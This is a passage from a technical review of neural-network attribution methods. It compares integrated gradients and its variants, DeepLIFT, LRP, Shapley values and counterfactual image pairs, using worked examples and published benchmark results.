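Guided IG, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, builds such a path in steps. At each step, it calculates the gradient and selects the features with the smallest slopes, typically the lowest 10% of those that have not yet reached their final values. It moves only these features towards x₁, then repeats until every feature has arrived. A feature with a large slope stays where it is until its slope falls or no other features are left to move.

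In the two-feature example, x₂ has the smaller slope at (0, 0), so Guided IG moves it all the way to 1 before it moves x₁. This gives x₂ a share of 0.004, the same as its effect when it changes first. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total (true change 0.989) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.964 | 0.025 | 0.989 |
| Split IG | 0.869 | 0.022 | 0.890 |
| IDG | 3.33 | 0.083 | 3.42 |
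| Guided IG | 0.985 | 0.004 | 0.989 |

All four methods rank the features correctly, unlike the gradient at (1, 1). Guided IG's result depends on where it starts. When it starts from (1, 1), where the slope of x₁ is zero, it first moves x₁ back to 0.5, then moves x₂, and finishes with x₁. The shares are then 0.987 and 0.003. The difference is tiny here, but ordinary IG does not depend on the starting point in this way, because swapping the inputs only reverses the signs of its shares.

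Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether high-ranked pixels lay inside the area people had marked as the object. Their score is the probability that a random pixel inside the area outranks a random pixel outside it, so chance is 0.5. With a black baseline, Guided IG raised the score on ImageNet from 0.655 to 0.712 for an Inception network, with similar gains for two others. But on 165 retinal photographs, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619. Forcing the path through 20 anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line, raised the score to 0.863. An unrestricted path can evidently do worse than a straight one, and the best number of anchors varies with the type of image.

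They also tried a test that needs no human annotations. Starting from an image, they moved to one random point, then another, then back to the image, and added up each pixel's shares over the three legs. They argue that each pixel's total should be zero because the loop starts and ends at the same image. Over 10,000 such loops, Guided IG's mean squared error was about four to five times smaller than IG's on two networks and 3.6 times smaller on the third. The comparison somewhat favours Guided IG, because the error is not scaled to the size of the shares and Guided IG is designed to follow paths on which shares stay small.

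*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changes the baseline as well as the path. The method takes a reference image from another class and repeatedly alters the image to be explained so that its activations in the network's second-to-last layer move closer to those of the reference. The sequence of altered images is the path, and the last one is the baseline. IG² then integrates the gradient of the original class's output along this path. Because each step changes the pixels that most affect the difference in activations, the output falls quickly and little of the path lies on a plateau.

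On ImageNet images and Inception-v3, IG² scored 0.805 at locating the marked object, compared with 0.536 for IG and 0.599 for Guided IG, both with a black baseline. When Zhuo and Ge inserted pixels in ranked order, IG² scored 0.656 and IG scored 0.476. In the deletion test, where lower is better, IG² scored 0.115 and IG scored 0.205, but a version of IG that uses ordinary images from other classes as baselines scored 0.116. Much of the improvement on that test may therefore come from replacing the black image.

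An experiment with images of defective silicon wafers measured the effects of the baseline and the path separately. With a straight path, replacing the black baseline with the generated one raised the location score from 0.732 to 0.845, and following the generated path as well raised it only to 0.849. The insertion score rose from 0.829 to 0.842 with the generated baseline, then to 0.898 with the generated path. For ImageNet images that contained distracting objects, references from closely related classes located the target better than references from other classes (0.905 against 0.864), but for images with plain backgrounds they did worse (0.755 against 0.781).

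For an input pair, IG² has a more basic limitation. If x₀ is the reference, the path leads to an altered version of x₁ with activations similar to those of x₀, rather than to x₀ itself. The shares add up to the difference between x₁ and the altered image. They show which changes to x₁ would make the network treat it like x₀, but not which of the actual differences between the two inputs account for the predictions. Zhuo and Ge maintain that the altered images stay close to real data, but they generate these images with the same kind of optimisation that produces adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a classifier.

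None of the published tests of the four methods directly measures how well a method explains a given pair of confident, opposite predictions. Most of the tests start from a blank image, and the scores depend on the pixels' ranking or location, so they do not measure the size of each pixel's share.

### The choice of path and baseline

Every path gives the correct total, but paths can divide it differently between the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 3), where the output rises by 1. On the straight line, x₁ is the smaller feature, so IG gives it the whole rise. A path that changes x₁ first gives the whole rise to x₂, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to increase. A path that changes x₂ first gives the whole rise to x₁. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring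 one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight line because it is the only path chosen without looking at the network that always treats interchangeable features alike. Two features receive equal shares if they have equal values at each end of the path and swapping them never affects the output. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG also has this property, which is possible because its path depends on the network, so symmetry is not a reason to prefer either method over the other.

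Baselines cause much of the difficulty in other uses of IG. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, object that a black image hides dark pixels and is unlike anything in the training data. Zhuo and Ge found a case where the drawbacks of a black baseline seem to outweigh the benefit of averaging. On photographs of faces, the plain gradient located the relevant area better than IG with a black baseline, scoring 0.748 against 0.705.

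With an input pair, there is no baseline to choose, since x₀ is the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that an explicit baseline can be an advantage because it makes the question explicit. Other methods avoid committing to one baseline. Expected Gradients, described in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), averages IG over many baselines from the data. *FRInGe* (2026) defines its reference as a state in which the network's output is maximally uncertain between the classes. Either may be a sensible way to explain a single prediction, but neither explains the difference between x₁ and a particular x₀.

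Goh and colleagues average first-order estimates from random points near the input instead of using a fixed baseline. They considered using training images at which the predicted class switches, but worried that these would be too far from the input for a Taylor approximation to work. Points near x₁ avoid this approximation error only because they stay on x₁'s side of the rise.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from the line between x₀ and x₁. If every point on the line is equally likely, the gradient at position t gets a weight of t, because IG includes that gradient only when the baseline lies before t. The features' shares then add up to f(x₁) minus the average output along the line. For log-odds that rise evenly from −5 to 5, this sum is 0.493, half the true change in probability. The weight is also greatest at x₁, where the gradient of a confident prediction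 is close to zero.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, propose judging explanations by how far the sum of the shares falls short of the total it should equal, instead of by deletion tests. This would reveal when the path average uses too few steps, and that IDG lacks completeness. It can't show which of two complete attributions is better, such as those that different paths give for min(x₁, x₂).

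A straight line can also pass through inputs that make no sense. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the midpoint between two word vectors usually doesn't correspond to a word. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises the same concern about models of physical systems, where a line between two realistic states can cross states with no physical meaning. IG includes the network's gradients at these inputs, though training may have done little to determine those gradients. The problem should be smaller when one endpoint is a generated counterfactual image, which can differ from the original in fewer respects. Guided IG still has the problem because its intermediate images mix pixels from each input with pixels whose values lie between the two.

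Pramanik and colleagues raise a different objection, that IG can return zero when the whole line lies in a flat region. Their example is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) between (−1, −1) and (0, 0). The unit is off along the entire line, so all gradients and shares are zero, although increasing x₁ from 0 to 2.1 would turn it on. But the output is 0 at both inputs, so there is no difference to explain. If the second input were (2, 2), the unit would turn on two-thirds of the way along the line, and IG would give each feature a share of 1, which adds up to the output's rise of 2.

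IG can give a feature zero attribution even when the output changes. Zhuo and Ge use the function max(x₁, x₂ − 1), which rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 3 at (3, 3). On the straight line between these points, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so IG attributes all 3 units to x₁ and none to x₂. Yet changing x₂ from 0 to 3 with x₁ still at 0 would raise the output by 2. IG² does give x₂ a share, but its path from (3, 3) ends at (0, 1) rather than (0, 0), so it omits a third of the difference in x₂.

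## Replacing slopes with measured differences

For a function of one variable, the average slope between two points is the change in output divided by the change in input. IG estimates this average from many gradients, but evaluating the function at the two points gives it exactly. A single ratio for the whole network can't divide the output change among many features, but the ratio does work for a single ReLU, tanh or sigmoid unit because each has one input and one output.

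### DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, build DeepLIFT on these ratios. It runs the network at both inputs and records the activation of every unit. If a unit computes y from u, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative dy/du with

m = Δy/Δu

where Δ is the change between the two inputs. If Δu is close to zero, the software uses the derivative instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. Linear layers need no special treatment. If u = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, then Δu = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ, so each ratio is the weight itself and the constant b cancels.

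The method then multiplies the ratios along each route from a feature to the output and adds the products, as backpropagation does with derivatives. A feature's share is this sum times the feature's change. At each unit, the inputs' contributions add up to Δu, so multiplying them by Δy/Δu makes them add up to Δy. This holds through every layer, so the shares satisfy completeness.

In the two-feature example, the hidden unit computes h = max(0, u) with u = 1 − 2x₁, and the log-odds are z = 5 − 10h + 0.5x₂. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the steps from x₁ to the probability p are:

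| Step | Ratio of changes | Slope at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to u | −2 | −2 |
| u to h | 0.5 | 0 |
| h to z | −10 | −10 |
| z to p | 0.0942 | 0.0041 |

The hidden unit's slope at (1, 1) is zero, but u fell from 1 to −1 and h fell from 1 to 0, so the change in h divided by the change in u is 0.5. Multiplying the ratios gives x₁ a share of 0.942. The share of x₂ is 0.5 × 0.0942 = 0.047, and the two add up to the true change of 0.989.

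The position of the corner no longer affects the shares. If the term min(1, 2x₁) becomes min(1, 10x₁), the hidden unit's ratio falls to 0.1 but the weight before it grows to −10, so both shares stay the same. In that case, the gradient at (0, 0) overestimated the effect of x₁ tenfold, and IG with eight steps missed that effect completely. DeepLIFT needs only one run at each input and one backward pass.

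In logistic regression, the Rescale rule and IG give identical shares, because both divide the change in probability in proportion to each feature's contribution to the log-odds. Sarpong and Commey describe a wider equivalence between the two methods in networks of linear layers and monotone units, as the change in the input becomes small. But in that limit both methods also approach gradient × difference, so the equivalence doesn't show that they agree when two inputs are far apart.

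Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the logit rather than the probability. In their example, the logit is z = x₁ + x₂ and the reference input is zero. The contribution of x₁ to the probability is 0.5 at (50, 0) but only 0.25 at (100, 100), although its contribution to the logit has doubled. The total rise in probability can't exceed 0.5 here, so a second strong feature reduces the contribution assigned to the first.

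### Layer-wise relevance and local root points

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it divides the output itself instead of a change in output. Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ to its inputs in proportion to what they contribute to it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the activation of input i times its weight. In ReLU networks without bias terms, this basic rule is equivalent to gradient × input, so it has the same weakness at a flat endpoint. At (1, 1) in the two-feature example, the hidden unit's activation is zero. It therefore has no relevance to pass to x₁, even though its fall from 1 to 0 raised the log-odds by 10.

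Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor decomposition expands one unit at a time and leads to rules of this kind. An active ReLU is linear down to the boundary where its output reaches zero, so a first-order expansion around a point on that boundary has no remainder.

To find a root, one starts at the unit's current inputs x and moves along some direction v until the output reaches zero. Input i then gets the share

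Rⱼ · wᵢvᵢ / Σₖ wₖvₖ

These shares add up to Rⱼ for any usable direction, so the choice of v is free. For example, the unit max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) has an output of 2 at (1, 1). Three roots divide it as follows:

| Direction of movement | Root point | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the weights (the w² rule) | (0.2, 0.6) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Straight towards zero (here, the z⁺ rule) | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.33 | 0.67 |
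| Changing x₁ only | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Montavon and colleagues choose a rule according to the range of values the inputs can take. The w² rule uses the nearest root. The z⁺ rule keeps the root among non-negative inputs, which suits layers that receive ReLU activations.

Given a pair of inputs, we can instead move along the difference between them. For a unit that is off at x₀ and on at x₁, the shares then exactly match those of the Rescale rule. For a unit that is on at x₀ and off at x₁, like the one in the two-feature example, Deep Taylor decomposition has no relevance to divide at x₁, but the Rescale rule can still divide the change in activation.

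This freedom is greater in deep networks. To continue past the last layers, Montavon and colleagues approximate each unit's relevance as its activation times a constant. Sixt and Landgraf object that this factor can be constant only within one linear region. They also examine the exact recursive method, in which each expansion differentiates the relevance from the layer above. If the root points in that layer depend on its inputs, their derivatives enter the result. The theory barely restricts these derivatives, so they conclude that it can justify any explanation.

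The z⁺ rule passes relevance backwards through matrices with no negative entries, and the product of many such matrices quickly approaches a fixed pattern. After normalisation, the heat map can look the same for a different class or with randomised weights in the last layer. Such a map can't explain why a prediction switched classes. Using the basic LRP rule in the final layers makes the map depend on the class again, but Sixt and Landgraf point out that this may only rescale the cells of a coarse grid, such as 8 by 8.

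Scores that add up correctly are weak evidence for any of these rules. Montavon and colleagues note that spreading the output evenly over all pixels, or giving all of it to the first pixel, would also produce non-negative scores with the right total.

### Changing the features and running the network again

The most direct approach is to change one feature, run the network and record the difference. In the two-feature example, changing x₁ alone from (0, 0) raises the probability by 0.987, and changing x₂ alone raises it by 0.004. Starting from (1, 1), changing x₁ back alone lowers it by 0.985, and changing x₂ back alone lowers it by 0.003. The sums, 0.991 and 0.988, both differ from the true change of 0.989.

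Deng and colleagues explain such gaps with the Taylor series. Changing one feature captures the terms of every order that involve only that feature, but misses the terms that multiply features together. The missed terms are small here because x₂ has so little effect.

Adding up the effects of changing each feature alone can give an error as large as the whole change in output. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network that computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). Starting from (1, 1), setting either feature alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both features seem irrelevant. Starting from (0, 0), setting either feature alone to 1 raises the output by 1, so the two effects add up to twice the true rise.

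The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, restores completeness by changing the features one after another and averaging each feature's effect over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their values from x₁ and the others have their values from x₀. With d features, the share of feature i is

Σ_S |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

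where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S change before i. Within each order, the effects add up to the true difference, so their averages do too.

Two features can change in only two orders. In the two-feature example, x₁ raises the probability by 0.987 if it changes first and 0.985 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.986. The value for x₂ is 0.003. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), each feature gets half of the total change.

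### Why the divisions differ

The three complete methods rank the features of the two-feature example in the same order but divide the total differently:

| Method | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.942 | 0.047 | 0.989 |
| IG | 0.964 | 0.025 | 0.989 |
| Shapley value | 0.986 | 0.003 | 0.989 |

If they explain the log-odds instead, all three give x₁ a share of 10 and x₂ a share of 0.5. The disagreement therefore comes from the sigmoid, which makes the effect of one feature on the probability depend on the other.

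The Shapley value measures the effect of x₂ only before or after x₁ has made its whole change, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. DeepLIFT gives x₂ credit at the average rate for the entire rise, 0.0942 per unit of log-odds. With IG, half of the change in x₂ coincides with the steep rise and half comes after it, so its share for x₂ falls between the other two.

The methods can differ more when the features are more evenly matched. In the earlier logistic regression example, three features contribute 6, 5 and −1 to a rise in the log-odds from −5 to 5. DeepLIFT and IG both give them 0.592, 0.493 and −0.099 of the rise in probability. Their Shapley values are 0.649, 0.418 and −0.080.

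Among methods that switch whole features between two values, only the Shapley value satisfies all four properties that Sarpong and Commey list: completeness, equal shares for interchangeable features, nothing for features that have no effect, and linearity. IG is the only path-following method that satisfies a related set of properties, so the choice between the two depends on which changes the user cares about. For someone who can only switch x₂ on or off, a share of 0.003 describes its effect much better than 0.047 does.

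Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, to come closer to the Shapley value. At each unit, it groups the positive and negative contributions separately, then averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups can change. For min(x₁, x₂), RevealCancel gives each feature half the credit, whereas the Rescale rule gives it all to the smaller feature. But the two rules give the same result in the two-feature example, where both features raise the log-odds. In the three-feature example, applying RevealCancel to the sigmoid gives 0.540, 0.450 and −0.004, which is further from the Shapley values than the Rescale rule's result.

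Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient × input, IG and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clearly present pattern a total score of zero or less, while RevealCancel never did. Using the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer produced less noise than using RevealCancel throughout.

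"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" also uses attributions to choose which pixels to erase so that a classifier mistakes one handwritten digit for another. Erasing the pixels chosen with RevealCancel changed the log-odds most across 1,000 images, and using the Rescale rule instead gave worse results. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, so saturation was probably not a major problem on these simple images. Captum's implementation, *DeepLift*, supports only the Rescale rule, so its results do not benefit from RevealCancel.

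Different methods often give conflicting explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may arise because the methods use different baselines, and using an input pair would remove that source of disagreement.

### Equivalent networks

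Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. Their example consists of these networks:

- f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

f and g give the same output for every input. Between (0, 0) and (3, 1), both outputs rise from 0 to 1, but the Rescale rule gives the features shares of 1.5 and −0.5 in f, and 2 and −1 in g. In f, the input to the outer unit rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises by only 1, so the rule halves the features' contributions of 3 and −1. In g, an inner unit reduces the contribution of x₁ to 2, and the outer unit passes its input on unchanged. IG and the Shapley value give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because they depend only on the function the networks compute.

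Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule failing for ratios of changes. But the formula they give for a single chain is an identity, since the intermediate change cancels. The problem arises when a unit combines several features, because the rule then scales all their contributions by the same ratio.

The objection is serious for a user who asks what accounts for the difference between two outputs, because f and g produce the same outputs. It matters less to someone studying how a particular network reaches its answer. The example contradicts a table in which Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule as independent of the implementation, but it does not show how large the effect is in trained networks.

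### The cost of re-evaluation

Re-evaluating the model avoids this objection but takes many runs. An exact Shapley value for d features takes 2^d runs, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, even a single ordering of the pixels takes 10,000 runs, compared with 20 to 300 gradient calculations for IG.

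Averaging over a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled. Changing whole patches of pixels at once also saves runs, but then every pixel in a patch gets the same score.

The intermediate inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. When only some pixels have been switched, the image combines pixels from two photographs, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this could distort the attributions. If two features are always equal in real data, the network may never have been trained on (1, 0) or (0, 1), yet the Shapley value depends on its outputs for those inputs.

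One remedy is to fill in the unchanged features with values that are plausible given the changed ones. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about whether this improves explanations or confuses correlation with influence. For an input pair, filling in values also changes the question, because those values no longer come from x₀.

The Rescale rule runs the network only at the two inputs being compared, so it avoids unusual inputs but can miss effects that cancel. For the earlier example of max(0, 0.9x₁ − x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the rule gives both features zero. The Shapley value gives them 0.45 and −0.45 because it also uses the output at (1, 0). If that combination of features could never occur, the zeros might be the better description.

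## Evidence from image pairs with opposite predictions

Two unrelated photographs differ at nearly every pixel, so it is hard to tell which differences cause a classifier to make opposite predictions. Pairing a real image with a counterfactual, a version altered so that the classifier assigns it to another class, leaves fewer differences to consider. If the alteration preserves the background, lighting and orientation, most of the remaining differences should affect the prediction. Copying parts of one image into the other then shows which parts do.

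In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021), Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues used such pairs to compare attribution methods, including gradient × difference. For each pair of classes, they trained a cycle-GAN, a pair of image generators that learn to translate one class into the other and back without matched examples. The generators can easily learn to leave an image as it is, which favours small changes. Eckstein and colleagues kept a translated image only if the classifier gave the new class a probability of at least 0.8.

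Each attribution method then gave every pixel a score. Gradient × difference multiplied the gradient of the new class's probability at the counterfactual by the difference between the images, then took the absolute value. IG and DeepLIFT used one image of the pair as the baseline for the other. Two comparison methods used random scores and the plain difference image, which shows how much each pixel changed and uses nothing from the classifier.

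The test copies a method's highest-scoring pixels from the real image into the counterfactual and runs the classifier on the hybrid. It repeats this with increasingly large masks and records how much probability the original class regains each time. The method's score is the area under the curve of regained probability against mask size, averaged over images and pairs of classes. A score close to 1 means a few pixels were enough to restore the original prediction.

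This test can detect a poor feature ranking in the two-feature example, where a hidden unit switches off halfway. Let (0, 0) be the real input and (1, 1) the counterfactual. The gradient at (1, 1) ranks x₂ first, but copying x₂ back restores only 0.003 of the original class's probability. Copying x₁ as well brings the total to 0.989. Connecting these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.25. IG and DeepLIFT rank x₁ first. Copying x₁ back alone restores 0.985, and the area under the curve is 0.74.

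### Scores on four sets of images

The hardest of the four sets contains electron microscope images of synapses in the fly brain. The classifier identifies which of six neurotransmitters a synapse releases, which human experts cannot do from the images. MNIST contains handwritten digits. Eckstein and colleagues drew the other two sets. In Disc-A, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even, and in Disc-B it depends on which of three shapes is missing.

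| Images | Gradient × difference | IG | DeepLIFT | Plain difference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly synapses | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| MNIST | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Disc-A | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the difference image by the endpoint gradient improved the score by 0.02 on the synapses but nowhere else. Eckstein and colleagues give no margins of error, so even that gain could be noise. A second network design gave similar results. On MNIST, the plain difference image scored 0.83 and the other three scored 0.80 to 0.82, while on Disc-B all four scored 0.98.

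The methods tied on the simpler images because the cycle-GAN often changed little besides the digit or shape that mattered, so the difference image was already a good explanation and there was little for the slopes to correct. Copying may also have hidden some differences between the methods. To avoid sharp edges, Eckstein and colleagues closed gaps in the masks with a 10-pixel window, then blurred the masks with a standard deviation of 11 pixels. If they used the same settings on MNIST, where images are only 28 pixels wide, quite different maps would have produced similar masks.

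On the synapses, the difference image was less accurate, probably because the generator also altered texture that the classifier ignores. IG and DeepLIFT improved on it by 0.12 and 0.16. The network's behaviour between the two images therefore helped show which changes mattered, but the gradient at the counterfactual captured little of that information.

Saturation inside the network would produce this result, but the experiment does not rule out other causes. With six classes, the gradient at the counterfactual may contrast the new class mainly with classes other than the original one. The gradient at the real image would have avoided this problem, but Eckstein and colleagues did not test it. Dropping the sign, which their formulas for IG and DeepLIFT keep, could also worsen the gradient method's results, because a pixel whose change opposed the new class then ranks as highly as one whose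 change supported it.

Eckstein and colleagues used the endpoint gradient more successfully on the synthetic images by adapting Grad-CAM. They multiplied the gradient at the counterfactual by the difference between the two images' activations in a late layer. This scored 0.95 on both Disc-A and Disc-B, the best result on each. Running both images through the network up to that layer gives the exact change in its activations, so the tangent has to approximate only the layers after it. But Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, which suits large shapes better than fine detail. The adapted version scored 0.73 on MNIST and 0.62 on the synapses, slightly below the plain difference image.

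The experiment also supports using counterfactual images as baselines. On the synapses, replacing a zero baseline with the counterfactual raised IG's score from 0.56 to 0.75 and DeepLIFT's from 0.43 to 0.79, but gradient × input gained only 0.04 when it became gradient × difference. On Disc-B, IG with a zero baseline did no better than random scores. Part of the gain comes from the test itself, because copying a pixel that is identical in both images cannot change the prediction, and any method that multiplies by the difference ranks such pixels last.

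### Errors the score cannot detect

The masks depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so multiplying the map by any positive number leaves its score unchanged. In the logistic regression example with logits of −5 and 5, gradient × difference and IG divide the credit in the same proportions. With the signs kept, they would get the same score, even though gradient × difference accounts for only 0.066 of the change in probability and IG accounts for all 0.987. The near-ties on MNIST and the synthetic images could therefore occur even if the endpoint estimates were far too small. Comparing the sum of each map's signed values with the actual change in probability would have shown whether they were, but Eckstein and colleagues do not report the sums.

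Their pairs may also be less extreme than a pair with probabilities near 0 and 1. In a two-class problem, the threshold of 0.8 corresponds to log-odds of only 1.4 and makes the factor p(1 − p) equal to 0.16, not far below its maximum of 0.25. Many counterfactuals may have scored much higher, but without the distribution of scores one can't tell whether the endpoint gradient did worse on the more confident pairs.

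### From paired images to QuAC

Eckstein and colleagues introduce gradient × difference as a first-order Taylor expansion, but they do not discuss how far from the counterfactual the expansion stays accurate. They present all their methods together as improvements over explanations of a single image.

Eckstein, Bukhari and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminative Attribution from Paired Images*, extended the evaluation to six sets of images. The project page, *DAPI*, reports a comparison with an earlier method by Goyal and colleagues, which looks for regions to swap between two real images. Eckstein, Bukhari and colleagues argue in the abstract that paired images are better for understanding fine differences between classes, especially in biology, where people have little idea what to look for. This argument does not rely on the gradient's short range.

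The group applied the approach to biology in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024), where the classifier identified the transmitter of 87% of individual synapses. They used a modified version of DeepLIFT, the method with the highest synapse score, with the counterfactual as the reference. After finding a small region that switched the prediction when copied between the images, they looked for differences by eye. They accepted a feature only if it appeared in both directions of translation. For example, turning a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine synapse brightened the cleft between the neurons, and the reverse translation darkened it.

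They then checked features on 222 real synapse images, with annotators who did not know the predicted transmitter. Acetylcholine synapses had brighter clefts than GABA and glutamate synapses, and glutamate synapses had larger vesicles than GABA synapses. This confirms that the generator had found real differences between the classes. It is weaker evidence about the attribution method, because a person comparing the two images might have noticed the same differences without a map, and the classifier might not use them.

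Funke Lab's *QuAC* (2024) describes tests of the group's later method, quantitative attribution with counterfactuals, on the fly synapses and on artificial images of protein clumps in cells, where the differences between classes are known. The tutorial, Funke Lab's *Discriminative attribution from Counterfactuals*, uses IG between the real image and its counterfactual, with black-baseline IG for comparison. It leaves out the endpoint gradient without giving a reason. It also notes that the generator can change regions it doesn't need to, which is the situation in which the endpoint gradient did worst.

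QuAC also reduces the damage that a poor attribution can do. Funke Lab's *Scoring attributions using QuAC* treats the maps as a source of candidate regions from "heuristic methods". QuAC then creates a mask and measures how the hybrid image changes the classifier's output. If the map ranks pixels badly, the final region will probably be too large or have a low score, but the reported effect on the prediction is still a measurement. Errors in the attribution's scale do not matter, because QuAC does not use the sizes of the pixel scores. However, it measures only the effect of the whole region, not how much each pixel contributed.

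### Counterfactual baselines in medical imaging

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tested counterfactual baselines by a different standard, whether the explanations agreed with regions that mark disease. They explained predictions for 80 pressure recordings of swallowing (manometry), 263 chest X-rays with a collapsed lung and 277 brain scans with tumours. A black baseline gives dark pixels little credit, which is a problem in manometry because low pressure can itself be the sign of disease.

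They generated a healthy version of each image in two ways. One used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. They adjusted the code until the classifier gave the healthy class a probability of 0.99, or until 50 steps had passed. The other method added noise to the image and removed it with a diffusion model steered towards healthy images, without consulting the classifier. Geiger and colleagues then applied IG from the healthy version to the original and measured the share of the total attribution that fell outside the annotated region. Lower values are better:

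| Explanation | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| IG, blurred baseline | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| IG, random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| IG, VAE counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| IG, diffusion counterfactual | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Plain difference, VAE | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Plain difference, diffusion | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

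A counterfactual baseline gave the best result on each set. On chest X-rays, however, the improvement was small, and the VAE counterfactual did slightly worse than a blurred image. Geiger and colleagues describe the reduction as substantial on all three sets, which overstates the chest result. A random healthy image was a much worse baseline than a healthy version of the same patient's image.

The gap between IG and the plain difference image is larger on the brain scans than on the fly synapses. The diffusion model changed the average pixel inside the tumour about five times as much as the average pixel outside it. But tumours cover only a small part of the image, so 90% of the total change fell outside them. Weighting the changes by the average gradient, as IG does, reduced that share to 60%.

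Geiger and colleagues did not test gradient × difference, so we can't tell from their study whether an endpoint gradient would have produced some of this reduction. The VAE pairs would be a good test. At a counterfactual with a healthy probability of 0.99, p(1 − p) is about 0.01, and comparing the endpoint gradients of the probability and the log-odds would distinguish output saturation from internal saturation.

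Their theory does not settle the matter either. They prove that if a perfect counterfactual differs from the image only at the diseased pixels, IG assigns zero to all other pixels. This follows from the factor Δᵢ, which is zero wherever the images agree, so gradient × difference and the plain difference image also assign zero there. A second theorem gives an upper bound on the difference between IG's attributions and the ideal ones, and this bound is proportional to the baseline's distance from the perfect counterfactual.

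To test this relationship, they implanted tumour-shaped objects in healthy brain scans, so that the original scans were exact counterfactuals. The maps became less accurate as the baseline changed from the exact counterfactual to generated ones, and then to a black image. This supports choosing a close baseline, but again only for IG.

The study's comparison of Guided IG with ordinary IG needs caution. Guided IG computes its own path between the images, yet it matched ordinary IG with a black baseline to the last printed digit on all nine reported averages. Kapishnikov and colleagues had found large differences between the two methods, in both directions. The path in this implementation may have stayed close to a straight line.

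Annotated regions are also an imperfect standard for judging explanations of a classifier. A network may detect a collapsed lung partly from something elsewhere in the X-ray, in which case an accurate map should highlight that too. Geiger and colleagues considered this possibility when a map restricted to the annotated region did poorly in tests that replaced pixels and measured the loss of confidence. They could not tell whether the network was using other regions or reacting to the unnatural images the replacements produced.

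### Dependence on the generator

Every method that multiplies by the difference between the images, including gradient × difference and IG, assigns zero to any feature the generator did not change, even if the classifier relies on it. The difference image does the same. Eckstein and colleagues also warned in 2021 that generators of this kind sometimes learn only part of the variety in a class, so the pairs may omit some of the features that distinguish it.

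Some medical studies use a plain difference image as the explanation, although it is the most vulnerable to generator errors. *Development of a deep learning method to identify acute ischaemic stroke lesions* alters a brain scan until the predicted probability of a lesion is below 0.01, then uses the difference between the original and altered scans as the attribution map. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) trains a network to produce a change map that, when added to one kind of image, turns it into the other. Such maps show everything the generator altered, including changes that the classifier may ignore.

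The translation from diseased to healthy was far from complete in Geiger and colleagues' chest X-rays. They measured the distance between groups of images using the classifier's internal features. Diseased images were 414 from healthy ones, VAE counterfactuals were still 388 away and diffusion counterfactuals were 348 away, while two groups of real healthy images were only 21 apart. Counterfactual baselines also helped least on the chest X-rays.

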